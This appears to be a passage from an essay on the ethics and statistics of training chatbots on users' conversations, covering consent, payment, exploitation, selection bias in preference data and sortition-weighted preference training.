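US rules on prison research, which date back to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Additional Protections Pertaining to Biomedical and Behavioral Research Involving Prisoners as Subjects* (1978), go further in addressing dependency. According to Brown University's *Prisoners*, the national commission behind the Belmont Report had found that prisoners often volunteered for medical research to get a competent medical examination. A check-up that would be a modest perk outside prison could be a prisoner's best reason to join a study.

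The current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Additional duties of the Institutional Review Boards where prisoners are involved*, requires ethics committees to compare the advantages of taking part in a study with life in that prison, including its medical care, food, amenities and opportunities to earn money. The committee may approve the study only if the advantages aren't so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks "in the limited choice environment of the prison". The risks must also be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept, and the committee needs assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part. These rules cover only research that the US health department conducts or supports. They are meant to be restrictive, and according to the National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), the default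 is that no such research should happen.

The rule doesn't apply to chatbot users, who aren't prisoners, but it handles free access better than a fixed limit like €100 does, because it compares an offer with what the person would otherwise have. A free plan is a small advantage for the lawyer with three other subscriptions and a large one for the immigrant with her doctor's letters. The condition about outside volunteers suggests a practical check. A project like WildChat, which asks people to let it publish their conversations, could make the same request of people who already pay for ChatGPT. If hardly any of them agree, free access is probably leading users to accept something that people with other options would refuse. Schools could easily adapt the parole condition by making sure no teacher can find out which pupils have opted out.

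The rule assumes that a big enough advantage impairs judgement, but neither Halpern and colleagues nor Ambuehl found evidence to justify a limit on those grounds. However, their participants were US patients and students in the United States and Germany, and none of the experiments took place where people had so few other ways to get what was on offer. *Incentives and Trust Are the Main Drivers of Recruiting Participants*, a survey experiment in six African countries, comes a little closer to those conditions. Payments made people more willing to take part in research online, and people who worried more about privacy were no less willing than others, unlike in earlier Western studies. The incentives may have outweighed their worries, or the worries may have been weak to begin with.

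### An experiment on sharing chats

The findings on payment and risk apply only partly to chats. A more valuable offer doesn't seem, by itself, to stop people from weighing a risk that someone has clearly described to them, but it would be rash to assume the same about a risk that nobody has described, or about people who can't do without the product. None of the experiments above offered access to a chatbot in return for real conversations, and none looked specifically at people who depended on what was offered.

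A direct test could combine the best parts of these studies. Researchers would offer existing users a better plan, worth say $5 or $20 a month, for letting a company train on their chats, and anyone who refused would keep their current plan. Half the users would see the usual short notice, and the other half would see one that described specific harms, as Singer and Couper's descriptions did. If the fuller notice had less effect on people offered $20 than on those offered $5, that would be evidence that the larger offer led them to misjudge the risk. The researchers would need enough dependent users to analyse separately, since an average across all users could hide a problem that affects one in twenty.

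After three months, and before any training, each user would see the conversations she had shared and name the lowest payment she would accept for them. This step corresponds to handing over the insects. Someone who had agreed for $20 a month and now wanted $200 could withdraw her chats. The researchers would also ask whether she wished they had never made the offer, which would help identify people who had agreed against their will.

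## Underpayment and the unfair sharing of burdens

A user can understand exactly what she is sharing, agree to it freely and still get a bad deal. *Paying Research Participants* (Largent and Fernandez Lynch, 2017) gives the example of Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. Her neighbour offers her $10 to shovel his driveway, take it or leave it. Cate knows that a fair rate is $50, but $10 is better than nothing, so she agrees. Nobody has threatened or deceived her, and she and her neighbour both gain. Largent and Fernandez Lynch still call this exploitation, because the neighbour has taken unfair advantage of her.

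Cate is better off than if her neighbour had never knocked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that someone in her position is worse off only by comparison with a fair deal, which would have paid Cate another $40. To know whether chatbot users are in the same position, we need some idea of what a fair deal for their data would be.

### What makes a price unfair

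Judging a deal's fairness by whether both sides gain equally gives strange results. Suppose someone charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water, and the hiker values staying alive at $1 million. The sale creates about $1 million of benefit, and the hiker gets 99.9% of it. If gaining more meant exploiting the other side, the hiker would be exploiting the seller. For the same reason, a company can't show that its terms are fair by pointing out how much people benefit from its chatbot. The immigrant who uses one to read her doctor's letters benefits a lot partly because her alternatives are so poor.

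In his theory of exploitation, Wertheimer says a fair price is what something would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. In such a market, the water might cost a dollar or two. Chatbot users are far from this market, since they know much less than the company about what their conversations are worth and can't easily offer them to a higher bidder.

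The fair price could still be very low. Richard observes in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages rely partly on Wertheimer's idea that exploitation happens in defective markets. If millions of well-informed people would let a company train on their soup recipes for free, the fair price of a recipe may be zero. Critics also doubt that a price is fair only if no pressure or ignorance affects it. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and that doesn't seem unfair.

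Nicholas Vrousalis has a rival theory that doesn't depend on price. He thinks A exploits B when A has power over B, gets B to act because of that power, and enriches himself as a result. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller has some power over a hungry customer, yet does nothing wrong if the price is fair.

The two theories can lead to different judgments about the freelance translator. Suppose the company tells her to share her chats or lose her saved threads, and pays her a generous $50 a month for sharing. Wertheimer might accept the price, but Vrousalis would object to how the company got her to agree. If she could refuse without losing anything but shared her chats for nothing, Vrousalis would have little to object to, and Wertheimer might have more. Most big providers let people opt out, so they are more open to the objection about price.

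Paying an unfair price may not be enough to make someone blameworthy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Ferguson argues that an exploiter must also believe, or be negligent in not believing, that the gain wrongs the other person. A company that knows most of its users have never seen the training setting would be easier to blame than one with good evidence that its users had seen it and didn't mind. In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Ferguson goes further and rejects the common view that unfairness makes exploitation wrong.

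A company could also reply that it had no duty to offer anyone a free chatbot, so a lopsided deal that helps people can't be worse than no deal. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim, and most who write about exploitation doubt it. Still, banning lopsided deals could hurt the people they help. A law against Cate's deal might leave her with no money at all, although if the neighbour badly needs his driveway cleared and can afford $50, it might get her $50 instead. Likewise, a company that makes a large profit from users' data could afford to improve its offer, whereas one that barely breaks even might withdraw it.

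### Fair pay and temptation

Ethics committees seem to face a dilemma because researchers who pay people too little may exploit them, and researchers who pay more may unduly induce them. Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe an "inverse relationship" between the two problems.

Underpayment and undue inducement depend on different things, so a committee has to do more than find the right point on one scale. Fair payment depends mainly on what a person contributes, while the difficulty of refusing depends on what else she has. Suppose $100 is fair for an afternoon in a study and the researchers offer $30. A lawyer will easily turn it down, but someone who can't afford dinner may find it almost impossible to refuse, even though it is unfairly low. Cutting the offer to $20 would hardly make it easier for her to refuse, and it would make the deal worse.

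Some researchers keep payments down by working in poor places, where small sums are very attractive. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, on research in Kenya, discusses this practice as "ethics dumping".

Largent and Fernandez Lynch accept that high payments might still unduly influence participants whose circumstances a committee can't foresee. Their examples include a concert pianist considering a study that could leave his fingers numb and a Jehovah's Witness tempted by a study that involves a blood transfusion. But they don't think committees should underpay everyone else to protect these few. Later trials by Halpern and colleagues support them on misjudged risk, but not on Al and colleagues' worry about people who join against their will.

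The form of a benefit can matter as much as its size. *What Are Fair Study Benefits in International Health Research?* reports the views of community members in Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast. Many feared that too many benefits would "corrode" people's reasoning. Some also worried about the effect on family and community values and on trust in the researchers, particularly if the benefit was cash.

### Asking whether payment is high enough

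Largent and Fernandez Lynch want committees to start by asking whether a payment is high enough, rather than whether it is too high. They think researchers should pay at least what people in the area normally get for similar time and trouble outside research. A homeless participant should get the same as anyone else, even if nobody else would hire him. They wouldn't necessarily reject a study that pays less, since some people would still choose to join it, but they would press the researchers to raise the payment. Low pay can also prevent a study from recruiting enough people, which may expose those who did join to risks for no useful result.

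Al and colleagues, who want to keep incentives small, reply that a small incentive can't exploit anyone. Researchers may exploit participants by compensating them too little, but no one is owed an incentive. If this is right, the two papers conflict less than they seem to. A study could pay $100 in fair compensation and add only a small incentive, and neither side would have much reason to object.

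In *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants*, Różyńska (2022) argues that the usual categories of payment mix two standards, because compensation is defined by its effect on the participant's finances and an incentive by the researcher's intention. She prefers to distinguish payments that only cover people's losses from payments that leave them better off. In her view, researchers may let the market set the amount of the second kind, but not below what people would earn elsewhere for similarly burdensome and risky activities. She mentions the local minimum wage as a common starting point.

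Her objection matters for chatbots because a company could call everything it gives users an incentive and conclude that it owes them nothing. Al and colleagues' argument doesn't support that conclusion. If sharing chats puts a real burden on users, compensating them for it comes first, regardless of the label the company uses.

But Różyńska doesn't think justice always requires payment. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch had compared using people's goods and services without paying for them to theft, unless they were intended as gifts. Różyńska answers that valid consent can turn an unpaid contribution into a gift. Someone who leaves the training setting on because she wants to improve the model has made a gift, and the company doesn't exploit her by accepting it. But people can't give a gift without knowing it, and many users have never noticed the setting.

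### What users contribute

Time is the easiest contribution to price. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler takes ten seconds to choose between two drafts. At $15 an hour, that is worth about four cents. If she made 200 such choices a year, they would take 33 minutes and be worth a little over $8, far less than the $54 or so that a year of ChatGPT Go used to cost in India. If only time counts, hardly any chatbot user is underpaid.

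Disclosure is harder to price. Grimwade and colleagues also asked the UK public what should determine pay in infection studies. People ranked the risk of serious side effects and death first, well above time. Only 1.1% thought this risk should make no difference to pay, compared with 37.1% of experts in such studies. The public favoured paying about three times the minimum wage. By their reasoning, the tenant should be paid more for mentioning her rent arrears than for the ten seconds she spent choosing.

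But a company that paid extra for risky disclosures would encourage people to make them. Anomaly and Savulescu want dangerous work to come with minimum safety standards as well as "danger money", and for private conversations the safety standards are much more useful. A company would do better to remove details of the tenant's arrears from its training data than to pay her a dollar for them.

A user in Hyderabad who switches languages halfway through a sentence makes no more effort than one who writes in English, but her conversations may be worth much more to a company that has few like them. Różyńska thinks a fair reward can reflect the special value of a participant's contribution, such as data on a rare disease. By that standard, two users who do the same amount of work could deserve different rewards.

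### Whether free access is pay

The obvious reply is that users already get something valuable in return, namely the chatbot. ChatGPT's settings make this hard to maintain.

| ChatGPT user | Pays money | Supplies chats for training |
|---|---|---|
| Free plan, default settings | No | Yes |
| Free plan, opted out | No | Only chats she rates |
| Personal subscription, default settings | Yes | Yes |
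| Business workspace, default settings | Yes | No |

If access to the chatbot were payment for data, free users who opted out would lose access, and subscribers who shared their chats would get a discount. Neither happens, so in that sense free users are paid nothing for sharing. Subscribers who share have an even stronger complaint, because they already pay money for the chatbot.

OpenAI could answer that this looks at each user separately. Perhaps it can afford a free plan only because most people share their data, in which case users as a group help fund the plan by sharing. Those who opt out would then benefit from other people's contributions. The political philosopher Stuart White makes a similar complaint about a universal basic income, which he thinks would let people benefit from a cooperative scheme without doing their part. But Anees Hassan, the doctoral student in Hyderabad who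 opted out, never agreed to such a scheme, and the company's own rules allowed him to opt out. He may also see adverts or subscribe later, so he isn't necessarily a burden on anyone. Outsiders can't tell how much data contributes to funding the free plan, compared with investors, subscribers and advertising.

Access can count as pay when it depends on sharing conversations, as with WildChat and OpenAI's free tokens. OpenAI's offer also shows that a company will sometimes pay for conversations it can't collect by default.

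A company could make access to its consumer chatbot count as payment for data by withdrawing it from people who opt out, but that would bring back the pressure on the translator and the pupil. In line with Grant and Sugarman's remedy, it could instead let everyone keep ordinary access and offer something extra for sharing, such as a higher message limit or a few dollars off a subscription. The extra could still tempt someone who didn't want to share, though refusing a higher limit is much easier than giving up the product.

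### Data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies owe users more for their data. Companies usually treat data as capital that they create by observing willing people. The paper argues that this ignores users' part in making the data, weakens their incentive to make it well and distributes the gains unequally. It proposes treating data at least partly as labour. Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote it, hope that this could give people income and a sense of purpose if automation removes many traditional jobs.

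Rating a chatbot's answer doesn't feel much like a job. A tenant who asks a chatbot for a letter to get her boiler fixed has to choose a version anyway. Professional annotators may compare very similar pairs of answers for a wage, but they follow instructions and have no use for the letter afterwards. The two tasks are therefore not equal work under a standard of "equal pay for equal work".

This is a good argument against paying her a wage, but a weaker one against giving her any share of the gains. Sawdust is a by-product too, and a sawmill can still charge for it. Something that takes little effort to produce can still be valuable, and most economists long ago gave up the idea that labour is the source of all value. Some users also do much more than click. If the translator spends an hour correcting a chatbot's legal Portuguese and explaining each mistake, she is doing work that companies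 pay specialists to do, even if she also needs the translation.

It is difficult to say what one person's share would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that chats from 100 million users add $1 billion a year to a company's profits. Let *V*(*N*) be the profit from *N* users' chats. The average contribution is

$$\frac{V(N)}{N} = \frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = \$10$$

but if one user left, the company would hardly notice, so her marginal contribution is

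$$V(N) - V(N-1) \approx 0$$

On an older economic theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Arthur Pigou and Joan Robinson, an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their marginal contribution. By that standard, the company could pay each user nothing without exploiting anyone, although together they had earned it $1 billion. Paying users their average contribution instead would give each of them up to $10, but the translator would get the same for an hour of corrections as someone else would for a soup recipe.

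The calculation also shows why a single user can't bargain. The company loses nothing if she leaves, but it could lose $1 billion if everyone did. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore look to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to give users more power. A union of chatbot users could ask for stricter privacy or better free plans, which many members might prefer to $10. Collective bargaining seems the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't depend on treating a thumbs-up rating as work.

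### Who bears the burdens

Even if every user got a fair price, the burdens of training could fall on the wrong people. In medical research, Largent and Fernandez Lynch hope that higher payments would spread the burdens by attracting people with more money. Al and colleagues fear the reverse, at least for healthy volunteers, since those who make a living from paid studies are mostly poor. Patients in trials tend to have higher incomes. In one study across five trials, an offer of £100 had its strongest effect on people with middle incomes, so we can't assume that money always draws in the poorest.

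The clearest divide among chatbot users is between consumers and organisations. A law firm with a business plan supplies no chats by default, but it gets a model that other people's chats may have improved. The firm contributes by paying for the service, while a person with a personal subscription contributes both money and chats.

Privacy risks also differ among people who share. Someone who asks about debt, asylum or a violent partner has more to lose than someone who asks for a recipe. Poorer people may have more of these sensitive conversations with a chatbot because they can't afford a lawyer or adviser, though that is a guess. If it is right, the same default setting puts a heavier burden on them.

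Free users may also wait longest for the results. When a company reserves its best model for subscribers, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4 at first, free users can help improve a product they can't yet use. *Benefits and payments for research participants* describes a "fair benefits" approach to international health research, which aims to give participants and their communities a fair return. For chatbots, this could mean that if a company uses conversations from India to train a model to handle mixed languages, free users in India get that improvement as soon as subscribers do.

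The companies' strongest argument is that free access mainly helps people who couldn't pay. If a company stopped collecting data and charged everyone $5 a month, the lawyer with three subscriptions would barely notice, but the immigrant might lose access to the chatbot. For ordinary conversations, the benefit of free access probably outweighs a small and uncertain privacy risk.

But this is an argument for free access, and companies already give free access to people who opt out of training. It would justify training on free users' chats only if the free plan depended on that training, and even then it wouldn't justify using every chat. A company could leave out conversations about illness, debt and violence and still have plenty of others to train on, such as those about recipes and cover letters.

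## Who ends up in the data

A user's preferences enter the training data only if she uses the product, lets the company use her data and gives some sign of what she liked. People drop out at each step, and a person who rates answers every day can count for far more than one who does so once a year. If a company also stopped training on conversations about illness and debt, it would protect people's privacy but change whose preferences it recorded. An immigrant who uses a chatbot mainly for help with her doctor's letters would almost disappear from the data, and people who ask for things like recipes would make up more of it.

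### Who uses ChatGPT and who shares

The best public figures on users are for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about a tenth of the world's adults. Users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. Among active users with typically male or female first names, the share with male names fell from about 80% just after the launch to 48% by June 2025. Use was growing faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones.

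OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends some of these figures to September 2026. It ranks countries by messages per person and splits messages by age group, but it doesn't give the number of users in each country or on each plan. It uses plans only to show how likely a message is to be about work. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many of OpenAI's users in India pay.

Outsiders know even less about who shares. No big provider seems to publish the proportion of its users who opt out of training. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out when they sampled messages to study what people use ChatGPT for, so their findings describe people who let OpenAI train on their chats. OpenAI could probably work out its opt-out rates, because for the same study it compiled daily message counts for all consumer accounts, along with each user's country, plan and, if given,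 age bracket.

The rules keep some groups out of the data, whatever their members want. An office worker whose employer pays for a business workspace contributes no chats to training by default. Meta AI doesn't let anyone opt out of training, so its data excludes nobody at this step. The provider with the worst consent terms may therefore have the most complete sample of its users.

### Who rates answers

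Users rate very few answers. They gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks and found thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 answers, or 0.6%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found ratings on under 2% of the reports that an AI tool wrote about scientific literature.

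Those are shares of answers, not of people, and no big provider seems to publish the share of its users who ever rate anything. The coding assistant's ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most about 120 of its 372 users, or 32%, rated an answer. The true figure could be much lower if a few people gave most of the ratings.

It is hard to tell what users think when they give no feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, because people who have what they need often leave without comment. Users of the coding assistant wrote extremely negative messages more often than extremely positive ones, though both were rare (about 0.2% and 0.03%). A company that learned from such messages would give annoyed users too much weight. If it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it could miss the worst problems. *Designing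 the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that when people were given scenarios in which a chatbot had done something potentially harmful, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact support. Some thought the thumbs were for voting. A user who got dangerous advice about her medication might complain by email and leave no rating.

There is little evidence that people who give feedback are also the heaviest users. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of AI chatbot users, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) report that 81.4% of those who finished the questionnaire used AI daily, against 28.7% of those who finished only part of it. But the second figure appears to count people who never answered the question about daily use as having said no. Of the 42 partial responders who seem to have answered it, 31 (74%) used AI daily, which makes the real gap quite small.

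There is better evidence that a few people supply a lot of the data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined a later version of WildChat with 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had a single conversation. It also took a random sample of 300 people from the 837 who had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. These 300, about one user in 9,000, had produced 2.6% of all the conversations.

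Changes in who gives feedback can also look like changes in what users want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had submitted with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. A growing share could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from changes in users' trust in AI and how much from changes in who gave feedback.

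### How a majority can reverse

Differences in who shares their data can reverse the apparent majority preference. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 paying users and 1,000 subsidised users, and the company wants to know whether users prefer short, friendly answers to longer, more formal ones. The short, friendly style is preferred by 70% of paying users but only 40% of subsidised users. Paying users are better at finding the privacy settings, so only 20% of them share their data, compared with 80% of subsidised users. Overall, 55% of users prefer the short, friendly style, but the shared data would show only 46% if, within each group, users who share have the same preferences as those who don't.

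| | Paying users | Subsidised users | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Prefer X | 700 | 400 | 1,100 (55%) |
| Share their data | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Share and prefer X | 140 | 320 | 460 (46%) |
| Weight for each person who shares | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted total for X | 700 | 400 | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) |

Most users prefer style X, but most of the people in the data prefer the other style. A reward model fitted to all users would score X higher than the other style by ln(55/45), or 0.20. A model fitted to the company's data would score X lower by 0.16, and training would push the chatbot away from the style that most users like. This error occurs even though people answered honestly and carefully, and collecting ten times as much data in the same way would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

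The standard remedy is to weight each person by the inverse of her group's sharing rate. Only one in five paying users shares, so each one who does stands in for five people (1/0.2). Each subsidised user who shares stands in for 1.25 (1/0.8). With *n* people sharing in each group *g*, a sharing rate of *s* and a proportion *p* of sharers who prefer X, the corrected figure is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_g n_g\, p_g / s_g}{\sum_g n_g / s_g} = \frac{200 \times 0.7 / 0.2 + 800 \times 0.4 / 0.8}{200 / 0.2 + 800 / 0.8} = \frac{1{,}100}{2{,}000} = 55\%$$

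Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. By a common rule of thumb, these 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 640 from a simple random sample, because the estimate depends so heavily on the 200 paying users.

Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who share have the same preferences as the people who don't. That could easily be false. Anees Hassan, the student in Hyderabad, opted out because he worried about data harvesting, and people like him may want different things from a chatbot. Suppose 70% of the paying users who share prefer X, but only 45% of those who refuse. Then 500 of the 1,000 paying users prefer X, and the true figure for everyone is 45%. The weighted estimate is still 55%, because the data from people who share hasn't changed, and the uncorrected estimate of 46% is much closer to the true figure.

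The company also needs to know each group's sharing rate, and none of the rates can be zero. If nobody in a business workspace shares, the company has no data from that workspace to weight more heavily. In practice, it would also have to account for how often each group rates responses, since a group that shares often but rarely rates will still be scarce in the rating data. Rating can also bring a user who has opted out back into the data, because OpenAI may train on a conversation that she rates.

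The 20% and 80% sharing rates are only illustrative. ChatGPT's free and paid personal plans have the same data-sharing default, so the real rates may be much closer together. If they were equal, the pooled figure would be right without any weighting, however different the two groups' tastes were.

A finished reward model is weak evidence of who supplied its preference data. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with the survey answers of different groups of Americans. The models tended to match the same groups best, including people from the South with less formal education and people with incomes under $30,000. These people didn't necessarily supply most of the preference data, because a reward model usually starts out as a language model and can pick up opinions from the text it was first trained on.

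### Choosing raters like a citizens' assembly

Governments that want ordinary people's advice sometimes convene a citizens' assembly, whose members they choose by lottery, with quotas so that the group resembles the population. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) apply this idea to preference data in a method they call Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO.

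One selection method starts with a pool of people who have already rated answers, then sets quotas for how many of each kind of person a panel should contain. Many panels could meet the quotas, so a computer program works out a lottery among them. The program makes the chance of selection as high as possible for the person least likely to be picked, then for the next least likely, and so on. Two people who fall into the same quota categories get the same chance.

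DemPO can then use the lottery in two ways. A *hard panel* is one winning panel, and the model learns only from its members. A *soft panel* keeps everyone but gives each person a weight equal to her chance of selection. If π*ᵢ* is that chance for rater *i*, and *Lᵢ* is the average training penalty over all the comparisons she made, the soft panel minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

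Because *Lᵢ* is an average, a heavy user who rated a thousand answers counts no more than someone with the same chance of selection who rated ten. Sana and colleagues also prove that the soft panel's penalty equals the average penalty over all the hard panels the lottery could produce.

In the example with style X, 200 paying users and 800 subsidised users are in the pool. Suppose the company wants a panel of 100, with 50 from each group. Each paying user has a 50/200 chance of selection, or 0.25, and each subsidised user has a 50/800 chance, or 0.0625. The soft panel then puts support for X at

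$$\frac{140 \times 0.25 + 320 \times 0.0625}{100} = 55\%$$

Inverse weighting gives the same answer, since it also counts a paying user four times as much as a subsidised one. The company only needed to know that the two groups are the same size, not how many people had refused to share. A hard panel would also contain 55 supporters of X on average, but any one draw could easily have 51 or 59. Both kinds of panel share the weakness of inverse weighting, because they contain only people who agreed to be in the pool.

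Sana and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset from 2024 in which people chatted with language models, scored several answers to each message and gave details about themselves. The usable data had 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age within a margin of 10%, so a group that made up 20% of the population had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that could meet every quota had 145 people.

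The team trained versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, on different parts of this data. To compare them by a standard that didn't come from PRISM, the team used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the versions' answers by how well they followed it. The table shows the results for the largest model. Each version's score is the average number of the other four versions it beat.

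| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0%. The ranking was the same for two smaller models, and the soft panel's lead over the unweighted data grew with model size.

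Representation alone seems unlikely to explain the hard panel's large lead. On average, hard panels have exactly the same target as the soft panel, so if the quotas explained the whole lead, it would be odd for one to do so much better. The team trained every model for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets were repeated many more times. The two models whose data was repeated most came first and second. Sana and colleagues retrained both for fewer steps and got the same order with somewhat smaller gaps, but the hard panel's comparisons were still repeated about 12 times each. A better test would add 145 people drawn at random without quotas. Until someone runs it, the soft panel's 52% is the fairer estimate of representation's effect, which is small.

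Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were from the US part of the study. Another 27 were from the UK, so a divorced Briton could fill a place meant for a divorced American. The quotas also covered one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of older people and Black people but hardly any older Black people. GPT-5.2's rankings were mostly consistent when it ranked the same answers again, but this doesn't show that the Americans who wrote the principles would have agreed with them.

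For chatbot companies, the missing quotas may matter more. None of the seven covers income, subscription or how much someone depends on the product. A company could easily add a quota for subscription plan, but a quota for religion would require asking people about theirs, which creates its own privacy risk. Sana and colleagues accept that quotas are imperfect stand-ins for values and don't by themselves make a model democratically legitimate.

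### Paying people to take part

Payment can bring in people who are missing from the data, which weighting and lotteries cannot do. Medical researchers have some evidence that paying participants makes their samples more representative.

Benson, Patel and colleagues reanalysed the Halpern trials, which had offered patients different amounts to join a study, and found that payment was associated with smaller enrolment gaps between Black and White patients. Penn LDI's *What Would It Take to Make Clinical Trials More Diverse?* (2026), a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, adds that both $200 and $500 eliminated the gap in the trial on stopping smoking. Gaps by sex, education and age also narrowed, but the changes were not statistically significant. Penn LDI reports 454 participants, although the original smoking trial made offers to 654 people. With so few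 people in each group, a gap may remain even when it is no longer statistically detectable.

Payment can close a racial gap in enrolment only if it attracts more of the group that was less likely to join. That improves representation, but it also resembles the unjust inducement that Halpern and colleagues looked for but did not find among lower-income patients. Benson and colleagues suggest that payment helps with barriers that may be more common among Black participants, and Penn LDI mentions lost wages and transport costs. If payment worked this way, it made joining easier for people who were already willing. The enrolment figures alone are not enough to tell whether this happened or whether people felt pressured to join.

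Much smaller sums can also raise enrolment. *Messaging informed by behavioral economics and representativeness in clinical research enrollment* (2026) reports a randomised trial that invited patients to join a research biobank, a store of donated samples linked to health records. Among 8,629 Black and Hispanic patients, 2.5% enrolled without payment and 6.8% with $25, so more than nine in ten still didn't join when paid. A 1% chance of winning $2,500 raised enrolment by about as much. According to Penn LDI's *$25 Nearly Doubled Black and Hispanic Clinical Trial Enrollment* (2026), payment also raised enrolment among people in disadvantaged areas and those on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. But because enrolment rose in all groups, the mix of people may have changed less than their number. *Financial Incentives to Increase Diversity of Older Participants*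 found that $25 raised enrolment in a memory research registry by almost 40%, from a low base.

In a Chicago study of larger payments, researchers mailed blood-sample kits to households and randomly offered them $0, $100 or $500 to send a sample back, according to Fierce Healthcare. The households knew they wouldn't learn their results, so curiosity about their own health couldn't explain who took part. The study's abstract, quoted in *Incentives matter for getting participation in clinical trials by low income households* (2024), reports large gaps in participation by race and income when the payment was lower.

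Payment can also help when weighting fails. In the version of the example where the paying users who refuse to share also like X less, the true figure was 45% and the weighted estimate was 55%. Suppose the company pays enough to persuade another 600 paying users to share, and their tastes are typical of the refusers. It would then have 800 people from each group, and the pooled figure would be 45.6%. The company would have asked most of the missing people instead of assuming that they agree with everyone else.

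But the incentive has to appeal to the people missing from the data. In the medical studies, a few hundred dollars often mattered to those people. In the example, the missing people are paying users, and free access is worthless to someone who already has a subscription. WildChat's offer of free ChatGPT would have drawn in still more people who couldn't afford to pay. Cash might persuade some subscribers, but if they needed $100 and everyone else needed $5, the company would be paying its richest users the most for the same data.

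Free access does improve representation at an earlier step, by letting more people become users. If the company in the example had no free plan and the subsidised users left, its data would show 70% support for X, which is further from the true 55% than the 46% it gets with a free plan and very uneven sharing. A company that wants to learn what Indians who can't afford a subscription think of its chatbot has to let them use it, but it can do that without requiring them to share data.

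A company probably doesn't need most of its users' conversations to find out what they prefer. It could invite a few thousand people at random from every plan, including those who have opted out of training, pay them all the same amount, and ask them to compare answers to prompts its staff wrote. Nobody would have to share a private chat. Some would still decline, and stock prompts would reveal little about what the immigrant needs from an explanation of her doctor's letters. But the company would know how many people it had asked and how many had declined, which it can't learn from a thumbs-up button.

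## Whether dependent users' choices reveal their values

A company could collect preferences from every kind of user and still misunderstand what they want. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler picks a friendly letter to the landlord because it is pleasant to read, and a week later the boiler is still broken. A student on a free plan with a tight message limit picks long answers because she can't spare a message for a follow-up question. A translator used to care about keeping an author's rhythm, but after a year of smooth machine drafts, that rhythm has started to sound clumsy to her. All three choose honestly, but the tenant's choice reflects a moment's approval, the student's reflects her message limit, and the translator's reflects a taste she picked up from the chatbot.

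People who don't depend on a chatbot also choose friendly letters that fail. But if the letters keep failing, a lawyer who subscribes to three chatbots will switch to another product, and the company will see that she has left. A dependent user will probably stay, which makes the problem harder for the company to notice.

### What people ask for and what they pick

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what 1,500 people wrote about how an AI should behave. The answers came from PRISM, the dataset that Sana and colleagues used to test DemPO. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. These figures are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

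Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked the facts in 50 of the conversations between PRISM participants and chatbots. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. They suggest that users may be making models less truthful without knowing it. That is plausible, but two cases are too few to show how often it happens.

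The choices also don't show that these two people didn't care about the truth. They probably missed the mistakes, most of which were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or made-up books attributed to real authors. People can only base a choice on differences they notice, so a click is evidence of how true an answer looked. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Another asked about COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

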